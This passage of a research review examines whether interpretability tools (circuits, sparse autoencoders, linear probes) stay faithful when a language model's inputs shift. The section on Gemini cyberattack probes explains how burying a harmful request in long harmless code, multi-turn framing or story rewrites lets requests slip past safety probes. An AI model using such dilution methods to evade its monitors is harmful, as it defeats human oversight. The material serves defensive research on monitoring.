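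They also calculate how many samples a developer needs to bound a circuit's bad cases. With about 1,050 independent samples, the developer can find a level of divergence that, with 95% confidence, at least 99% of cases don't exceed. The bound applies only to the distributions the samples come from, so a shift in either the test prompts or the reference prompts invalidates it.

### Prompts that break the rule

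The rule for the name circuit gives no answer if both names occur twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) creates this situation by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time. A second version also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times.

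The researchers measured the margin by which the network or the circuit favors the right name, as a difference in log probability:

| Prompt | Network | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

As the prompts get harder, the original circuit starts to outperform the network, so it no longer describes what the network does. Someone who checked only whether the circuit gives the right name would miss this and conclude that it generalizes very well.

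The ablation test itself causes this. In the full network, the attention heads that detect repeated names respond to both "John" and "Mary" on these prompts. The two signals compete, which lowers the network's confidence in its answer. On the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit contains only the path from the second "John" to these heads. Ablating everything else removes the competing signal from "Mary", and the circuit reliably suppresses "John".

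This explanation was outdated, but its circuit needed few changes. Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits and found that the network reuses all 26 attention heads of the old one. Adding 10 connections to the original 110 recovered about 77% of the network's margin when the name Mary appears twice, and adding 20 recovered 79% when the name appears three times. About a fifth of the margin remains unexplained. The three-step rule also needs replacing, because the network now has to choose between two repeated names.

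The old explanation had some predictive value even here. The researchers who found the circuit had used it to design similar prompts, and the network did worse on them, as they expected. *Interpretability in the Wild* acknowledges that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing about the circuit.

### One task, several circuits

Later work shows that researchers may need different circuits for different versions of the same task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the wording, difficulty or subject of four tasks and found a circuit for each version. They tested each circuit on the other versions. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

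A circuit found on some inputs can fail to match the network on other inputs from the same task. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions, where 1 would match the full network, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The mismatch can be even larger between individual prompts. In an example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), GPT-2 gave the right answer a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong answer, but a circuit found on another prompt from the same task gave the wrong answer a probability 0.22 higher than the right one.

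These explanations also look outdated because each version has its own circuit. A single circuit can cover several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Each circuit contained 5% of the network's connections, so covering both tasks didn't require a larger one.

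Even at 5% of the network, the circuit is hardly the short explanation that a safety case needs. Llama-3.1-8B has on the order of a million connections between components, so the circuit has around 50,000. Specifying which connections belong to it would take nearly 300,000 bits, and someone who had that list still would not know what the connections do.

People can at least partly describe how some of these circuits differ. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the name task. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. The network marked the right answer as the second item of a pair when that name came second, but relied on more general cues about sentence structure when it came first. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the groups depended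 on the wording instead.

If the inputs shifted from one order of names to the other, a GPT-2 circuit would therefore become outdated, but the new circuit would be about as easy to describe. It is less clear whether this holds for larger models. Franco and colleagues had a language model write and check short descriptions of the signals between components. The descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

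An old circuit may still work on new inputs even if those inputs yield a different circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models on a task in which the network continues a repeated sequence. The inputs differed only in how common their words were in the training data. The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and looked different. Yet the connections specific to one set of words also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

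Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained networks to use two different mechanisms, to check that their method could detect real differences, and it did. In the main experiment, therefore, the old explanation was still good, and the search had picked a different selection of interchangeable parts. A developer who reruns the search after a shift should test the old circuit on the new inputs before discarding it.

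A circuit can also transfer because it contains parts that the network uses for nearly everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. One standard method produced circuits made of whole attention heads and layers. With these, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did.

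Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of an example's circuit consisted of neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples. This variation is the closest thing to a sign of opacity in these studies. If almost every example involves different neurons, a neuron-level explanation may have to be nearly as long as a list of examples. But the variation appeared on ordinary test inputs, without any shift, and Li and Subramani take it as a sign that neurons are too fine a unit for describing a task.

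### Certified Circuits

If small changes in a dataset produce a different circuit, it is hard to trust that circuit on new inputs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove this instability. Their method works with any procedure for finding circuits:

1. Create 1,000 random versions of the dataset, deleting each example with probability $p$.
2. Find a circuit on each version.
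3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of these circuits, and exclude it if it is missing from more than a share $\tau$. In all other cases, abstain, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers any dataset that one can reach by adding, removing or replacing at most

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

examples. To see why, suppose two datasets differ in $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$ the random deletion removes all of these, and the same examples remain in both cases. A component's share of the votes can therefore differ by at most $1 - p^r$. If its share was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$, which gives the formula. In the main experiments on images, $p$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.95, so $r$ is 1 and the guarantee covers a change to a single image. With larger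 datasets the researchers reached a radius of 59.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit remains unchanged within this radius, but the formula supports only the claim that an included component keeps a majority of the votes. For example, suppose the search selects a component unless one particular image is present. Adding that image to the dataset lowers the component's share of the votes from 100% to 60%. This is still a majority, but it is below 95%, so the method abstains and the circuit changes.

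The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and usually at least as accurate. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, the certified circuits chose the right class for 94% of images and ordinary circuits for 60%. But the full network, a ResNet-101, was right for only 7%. A certified circuit and the network must therefore disagree on at least 87% of these images, so the circuit explains the network's behavior on them very poorly.

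The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, which makes high accuracy easier to get. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score for crocodiles. The experiment also can't show whether the network's behavior on ImageNet-A is opaque, because the researchers didn't test whether anything predicts the network's mistakes.

The results for GPT-2 are more encouraging. On a shifted version of the task with years, both the network and the certified circuit were always right. The certified circuit used 0.8% of the connections, compared with 4% for an ordinary circuit. On shifted prompts from a harder version of the name task, the network was right 79% of the time and the circuit 91%, so they gave different answers on at least 12% of prompts.

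Stability under a limited number of dataset edits covers few of the input shifts that a deployed model may face. In a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 59 edits could raise the share of long agent sessions from 2% to about 8%, but not to 40%. The guarantee also applies only to which components the method selects, so it doesn't limit how often the resulting circuit and the network disagree on new inputs. A search that reliably selects the same wrong components would also produce a stable circuit. Anani and colleagues advise against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of a model's behavior.

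## Do feature dictionaries and probes still work on new inputs?

Feature dictionaries and probes sometimes fail almost completely on new inputs, but some probes lose hardly any accuracy. When researchers have looked for a replacement, they have usually found a feature, dictionary or probe of about the same size that works on the new inputs. Both tools describe a network's activations, so a change in inputs can break them even if the network's answers still follow the same rule.

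### How a shift can misalign a dictionary

A layer of GPT-2 small represents each position in a text as a list of 768 numbers, called activations, which is a point in 768-dimensional space. Most of the squared length of these points lies along relatively few directions. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that on new inputs the activations concentrate along different directions, while the dictionary still fits the old ones.

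Let $h$ be the activation at some layer, and let $M = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ be its second-moment matrix, averaged over an input distribution. The $r$ leading eigenvectors of $M$ are the $r$ perpendicular directions that hold the most energy. Together they span the active subspace. Let $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projections onto the active subspaces for the old and new inputs, where a projection moves each point to the nearest point in the subspace. The dictionary also has a subspace, which consists of the $r$ directions in which its entries are strongest, with projection $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$. Lim and colleagues define the faithfulness gap as

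$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The gap is zero if the two subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are perpendicular.

They prove two bounds. One limits how far a shift can turn the active subspace:

$$\|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{old}}\|_F \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{old}}}\,\|M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}\|_F.$$

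Here $\gamma_{\text{old}}$ is the difference in energy between the weakest direction inside the old subspace and the strongest one outside it. If this difference is large, a small change in the second-moment matrix can rotate the subspace only slightly, so a dictionary that matched the old subspace will roughly match the new one.

The other bound relates the gap to the energy $L(\Pi)$ that is lost, on the new inputs, by keeping only the part of each activation inside a subspace:

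$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dict}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\Delta^2,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M_{\text{new}}$. In words, any misalignment loses some energy, and the extra loss is at most proportional to the square of the gap.

For example, suppose activations have only two dimensions and $r = 1$. On the new inputs, the strongest direction holds 9 units of energy and the perpendicular direction holds 1. The best possible dictionary loses 1 unit. A dictionary whose direction is 30 degrees off the strongest one loses $9\sin^2 30° + \cos^2 30° = 3$ units, which is 2 more than necessary. The squared gap is $2\sin^2 30° = 0.5$, and both bounds equal 2 here.

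### The gap in language models

Lim and colleagues trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B on text resembling each model's training data. They then measured the gap on web text from after the models were trained, on financial filings and on prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. With $r = 64$, the largest possible gap is about 11.3.

| Dictionary | Familiar text | Later web text | Financial filings | Falsehood prompts |
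|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, GPT-2 | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Transcoder, Pythia | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| Sparse autoencoder, GPT-2 | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Pythia | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The transcoders have a much larger gap on filings and falsehood prompts, as the theory predicts. The sparse autoencoders were badly misaligned even before the shift. Their gap was already close to that of two random subspaces of the same size, typically about 10.8 in GPT-2 and 11.1 in Pythia, so a shift could not make their alignment much worse.

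Whether a larger gap made the explanations worse is less clear. The researchers removed the 32 most important features for each prompt and divided the resulting drop in the network's score for the target word by the drop from removing all features. On familiar text, the transcoder's ratio was 1.011 for GPT-2 and 0.746 for Pythia. It did worse on new input than on familiar text in only one of the six combinations of model and input type, with a ratio of 0.737 for GPT-2 on the falsehood prompts.

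A value above 1 means that removing 32 features lowers the word's score more than removing all of them, so the remaining features must, on net, lower the score. The measure also starts from the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations rather than the original network. A high value therefore shows that a few features account for most of the dictionary's effect, but not that the dictionary is faithful to the original network.

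### What a better dictionary can fix

Lim and colleagues split the lost energy into two parts:

$$L(\Pi_{\text{dict}}) = L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) + \big[L(\Pi_{\text{dict}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}})\big].$$

Even the best subspace with $r$ directions loses $L(\Pi_{\text{new}})$, so a better dictionary of the same rank can remove only the part in brackets. This part made up more than 99% of the loss on the filings and falsehood prompts, for both models and both kinds of dictionary, and between 66% and 99% on later web text. But for Pythia's sparse autoencoder the share was about 99% on familiar text too, so a high share doesn't prove that a shift caused the loss.

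The removable part resembles an outdated explanation, because another dictionary of about the same size would fit the new inputs better. The other part does not always match how opaque the model is. Suppose a network's answers in region B come from a random table, while its activations there lie along the same directions as on familiar inputs. The gap would be zero and a dictionary could capture the activations very well, but the answers would have no short description. Conversely, a short formula could describe activations that follow a curve winding through all 768 dimensions, even though no small subspace contains the curve.

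The split also depends on $r$. GPT-2's dictionaries have 24,576 entries in a 768-dimensional space, so combinations of entries can normally represent any point in it. Keeping only the 64 strongest directions makes the math manageable, but a real dictionary is not limited to those directions.

### Realigning a dictionary without retraining

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, Lim and colleagues' repair method, works as follows:

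1. Collect about 2,000 unlabeled activations on the new inputs and find their $r$ strongest directions.
2. Rotate the dictionary's subspace onto these directions, choosing the rotation that changes its entries least.
3. Refit the entries to the new activations by least squares, with penalties for leaving the new subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary.

The whole repair can be calculated directly, without gradient training. It took half a second for GPT-2 and about three seconds for Pythia, not counting the search for good settings. Retraining from scratch took 39 minutes for GPT-2 and four hours for Pythia. On the falsehood prompts, the repair raised the GPT-2 transcoder's score from 0.737 to 0.963. Replacing the real activations with the transcoder's reconstruction changed the network's prediction loss by 0.0473 before the repair and by 0.0014 after it.

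For a sparse autoencoder on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. The method also improved the GPT-2 transcoder on familiar text, from 1.011 to 1.109, so some of its benefit probably doesn't come from undoing a shift.

Closing the gap isn't enough to make a dictionary useful. When the researchers rotated the GPT-2 transcoder without refitting it, its gap on the falsehood prompts fell from 7.63 to zero, but its score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. They used 32 directions here, so the largest possible gap was 8. The full method scored best but left a gap of 1.59. A developer could use the gap as a sign that inputs have changed, but not as a measure of how good an explanation is.

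The repair changes the dictionary's directions but not the encoder, which controls when each feature fires. A given input therefore activates the same features as strongly as before. But Lim and colleagues warn that the features' meanings may have changed, because a feature's direction determines its effect on the network. In one example, where the next word should be "American", three features together favored unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55 before the repair and favored nationalities by 1.39 afterwards.

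That change was an improvement, but a developer can't assume every change will be. In a wider test with three concepts, between 4% and 7% of the features' contributions changed sign. If a developer labeled a feature "deception" after reading the texts that activate it, the same texts will still activate it after a repair, so the label will look correct even if the feature now affects the output differently. A safety case that relies on the label would need new evidence of what the feature does.

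### Finding the right feature

A dictionary may contain a feature that works on the new inputs, but the developer still has to find it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable. They searched with 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading test in which only some questions can be answered from the accompanying passage. On questions of this kind, the best single features were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of all the activations.

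The researchers then tried the features and the probe on other datasets, and neither was reliable. In one layer, a few features matched the probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD but did badly on yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on questions about people's ages, which the model could answer only if it recognized the person as a celebrity. Both did well on equations that might contain an undefined variable.

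In an earlier layer, the dictionary did contain good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had found different ones. Combining several SQuAD features raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. The SQuAD features were outdated on these datasets, because other features could replace them without making the explanation longer. However, finding the replacements required labeled examples from the new datasets, which a developer may not have when deployment inputs change.

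Some linear probes work much better on new inputs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemma 2 to recognize prompts with harmful intent, then tested them on prompts from other datasets and prompts with new jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The linear probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. Probes that used about 20 features from a sparse autoencoder were also nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but distinctly worse on new ones.

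The autoencoder lost some of the information that probes need, and the loss hurt them more on new prompts. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its reconstruction instead of the real activations, AUROC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. A developer who tested only familiar prompts would have thought the loss negligible. The researchers had expected probes that use a few meaningful features to do better on new prompts, because they would have less room to pick up accidental patterns.

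The dictionary did help the linear probe in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions. A probe could therefore have learned to detect question marks. The researchers cleaned up such patterns before training their probes. Finding them doesn't necessarily require a dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar patterns with simpler methods. After these and other disappointing results, Smith and colleagues made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

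### Familiar concepts in new combinations

Even when every concept in a new input is familiar, the combination may be new. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this with artificial activations $y = Az$. The list $z$ gives the strength of each concept, and most of its entries are zero. The matrix $A$ is the true dictionary, which maps the concepts into fewer dimensions than there are concepts. In a small version, concept 1 appears only alongside concept 2 in training, but alongside concept 3 in the test. A classifier for concept 1 can do well in training by tracking concept 2 instead, and will then fail the test.

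Given the true dictionary, a procedure that searches separately for the few concepts that describe each input was right on about 97% of the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. The new combinations therefore didn't make the activations harder to describe. A classical method that had to learn the dictionary was right on 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe with many more concepts.

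Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size, even with more training data. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with a separate search for each input barely helped, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. Sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia may have a similar problem, since they were badly misaligned even on familiar text.

A good dictionary is guaranteed to exist for the artificial activations, but nobody knows whether one exists for real networks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested real models, but only on familiar kinds of input, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations of concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, their classical method averaged 95.8%, a linear probe 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%.

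Better training can make sparse autoencoders somewhat more robust. They are prone to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one's role. For example, a feature for words that start with S may end up firing only on short ones. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (*Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, 2026) suspect that absorption and poor results on new inputs both arise because training lets the autoencoder exploit words that often occur together.

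They therefore replaced a random 30% of the text fragments with "…" during training. On eight datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' tests of new inputs, this replacement improved probes on the autoencoder's features by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on the raw activations were still better. It also reduced absorption, though the Pythia autoencoder reconstructed the activations slightly less well, accounting for 71.3% of their variance, down from 72.2%.

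### Image features

The most favorable claim for sparse autoencoders on new inputs comes from image models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report that autoencoder features generalize better than the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that an image model produces for each picture. They trained one classifier on the embeddings and another on the features, both with ordinary photographs from ImageNet, and tested them on four other collections with the same kinds of object. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the embeddings and then with the features.

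| Image model | New photos | Sketches | Difficult photos | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The features did better than the embeddings in five of the 12 comparisons, including three of the four for DINOv2. But average accuracy across the four collections was lower with the features for all three models, and the largest change was a loss of almost nine points for DINOv2 on artistic renditions. For DINOv2 and CLIP, the features also did better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so some of the gains may come from a classifier that was easier to train. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that extensive tuning might have improved the classifiers trained on the embeddings. Features can help on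 some new inputs, but these results don't support the general claim.

### Long prompts to Gemini

Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini, its main family of language models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe developing such probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Training one on long prompts takes a lot of computing resources, since a single prompt can contain a million tokens (the pieces the model splits text into), and each token has its own activations.

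The researchers therefore trained most probes without long prompts, then tested whether those probes still worked on long prompts. In the long test prompts, the harmful request came before, after or among large amounts of ordinary computer code.

| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
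| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long input. Suppose the request has 200 tokens that each score 5, so its average on its own is 5. If the user adds 900,000 tokens of harmless code that each score −1, the average falls to about −1. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh the request if each gets a little weight.

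The probe that the researchers selected for further tests calculates a weighted average for every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score. Harmless code elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute this score, but longer prompts contain more windows and therefore more chances of a false alarm. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, about 1% of harmless 10,000-token prompts would trigger it, compared with 63% of harmless million-token prompts. The selected probe largely avoided this problem. A variant that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

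The attention probe was outdated on long prompts. The activations still contained the information it needed, since a probe of the same design missed only 1.3% of long attacks after training on long prompts. But that training cost 22 times as much, so developers have good reason to look for a design that doesn't need it.

Smith and colleagues' nearly perfect linear probe is consistent with these results. Their prompts were much shorter, and their best probes didn't average over the whole prompt. AUROC also measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, whereas a deployed probe needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts. If all scores are lower on long prompts, a probe can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones and yet miss nearly all attacks. The miss rates don't show how much of the failure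 a new threshold would fix. Either way, a high AUROC on new inputs isn't enough to show that a deployed probe still works on them.

The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such conversations, and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the prompts itself, it missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe's score was inconclusive gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. This combination will still miss a long attack if dilution lowers the probe's score so much that the prompt is classified as harmless without being sent to Flash.

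## Is a network's behavior harder to describe on unfamiliar inputs?

A network's behavior may well be harder to describe on some unfamiliar inputs, but nobody has shown that this is true of language models in general. The failures of circuits and probes are only weak evidence of opacity, because most of those that failed could be replaced by others of about the same size. We have reason to expect longer explanations where a network has memorized rare cases, relies on many narrow heuristics, or confuses features that seldom occur together. But some networks behave very simply on inputs far from their training data.

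### Memorized cases

A network can learn common cases from patterns they share, but it may have to memorize rare ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, counts a training example as memorized if the model labels it correctly but probably would not have without training on it. Many datasets have a long tail of rare cases with very few examples each. Feldman argues that a model may have to memorize the labels of these examples, even labels that seem useless, to get close to the best possible accuracy on new data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, describes a later proof of a similar result for one-of-a-kind examples, but cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

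Memorized cases can be like the random table in the two-region example, because each may need its own entry. Suppose a model has memorized unrelated answers to 10,000 rare requests, and each entry takes 40 bits. If a shift raises these requests to 20% of traffic, an explanation with a tolerance of 1% must cover at least 95% of them, which takes 9,500 entries, or 380,000 bits.

Memorized answers don't always need a long description. A model may have memorized the capitals of a hundred small countries one by one, but "it names the right capital" describes all its answers to anyone with an atlas. The description needs to list each answer only if the answers are arbitrary or wrong.

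Memorized cases may also combine according to a short rule. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. If a model has memorized 1,000 items and combines every pair by the same rule, an explanation of its behavior needs 1,000 entries and that rule, rather than a separate entry for each of the 499,500 pairs. A shift toward new pairs would then barely lengthen the explanation.

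### Many heuristics in place of one algorithm

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that Llama3-8B and three other language models do arithmetic in a messier way than the method children learn in school, which works for numbers of any size. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and traced the answers to individual neurons. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for each of the four basic operations.

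Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. Some respond when the first number is even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to a heuristic of this kind. Each heuristic adds a little to the score of the right answer, and together they usually make it the highest. When the researchers disabled all the neurons behind one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell from 95% by about 29 points on average.

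When the model is right, "it subtracts correctly" describes its answers, no matter how many neurons are involved. The heuristics matter more when the model is wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, to see whether too few heuristics applied to the wrong ones. On average, more heuristics applied to the prompts it got wrong, but their combined push toward the right answer was slightly weaker. Predicting a wrong answer would therefore require knowing how strongly each neuron promotes each number. Even without those strengths, a list of the heuristics at 20 bits per neuron would take 64,000 bits for each operation.

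That is much longer than a rule, but shorter than a table of the roughly 500,000 additions with results up to 1,000. The researchers used only correctly answered prompts to find the circuit, so it is also uncertain how well the heuristics account for mistakes.

A model doesn't seem to need new heuristics when the wording of a problem changes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic in symbols, words and code in three Llama models. The neurons' heuristics mostly agreed across the three formats, though less so for division or under a stricter definition of agreement. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that exact calculation and heuristics may also coexist in one model. If so, a shift in inputs could change which of them determines the answer.

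Harder versions of a task sometimes require much larger circuits. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied how language models perform tasks that require one to four closing parentheses. The table shows how many attention heads a circuit needed to recover at least 90% of the model's performance, counting a head separately at each position in the text. A dash means there was no such circuit to report, in some cases because the model never got the task right.

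| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 | 11 | 3,454 | – |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 4,902 | 6,748 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| Llama2-7b | 9 | 24 | 50 | – |
| CodeLlama-7b | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

The jumps in the GPT-2 models look much like a loss of compactness. However, CodeLlama needed fewer heads for three parentheses than for one, so difficulty alone doesn't determine circuit size. The researchers added heads in order of their individual effects, so a better search might have found smaller circuits. The tasks differ in difficulty, but there is no evidence that the harder ones were less familiar from training.

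### Interference between features

Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others. Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. The reading for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j),$$

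where the sum is the interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that interference usually stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can design inputs that activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data.

Suppose a network acts as if feature A is present when its reading for A exceeds 0.5. Feature B adds 0.4 to this reading when it is active, and feature C adds 0.3. If B and C never occur together in training, neither causes an error. On an input with both, the reading is 0.7, so the network acts as if A is present even though it is absent. A new use of the model could produce such an input by accident.

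Ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs, so a list of the pairs that cause errors could be very long. But the errors aren't arbitrary, because they depend on the angles between features. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used these angles to rank combinations of concepts by how likely language models were to fail on them, and found that interference helps predict failures. This is evidence that the errors follow a pattern, but the pattern still isn't short to describe. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama 3 8B, it takes about 41 million numbers to specify the directions of 10,000 features. A developer who knows which combinations are risky also doesn't know from that what the model will do when it fails.

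### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Interference seems to have caused one of the best-known cases of a simple explanation that failed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. On new pairs of places, all three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, so their behavior seemed to be well explained by saying that they followed the street map.

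The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were valid at each detour probability.

| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
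| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 32% of them contain at least one detour. The first model failed on 31% of routes, which suggests that almost any detour made it fail. The random-walk model handled detours much better, though its share of valid routes fell to 51% when the researchers forced it to take its lowest-ranked legal turn three quarters of the time.

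Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass above neighboring streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, and this map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had not learned a coherent map.

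*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found that the same model does contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. When they edited the position, the model usually chose its next turn as if the taxi were at the new intersection. The problem was superposition, meaning that the features for different intersections overlap, because the model stores 4,516 intersections mostly within 244 of its 1,600 dimensions.

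On some long rides, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens and the feature for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still a distance of at least 20 from its destination. These states make up only 0.1% of the training distribution, but they made up 5.4% of the states in the test that produced the strange map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

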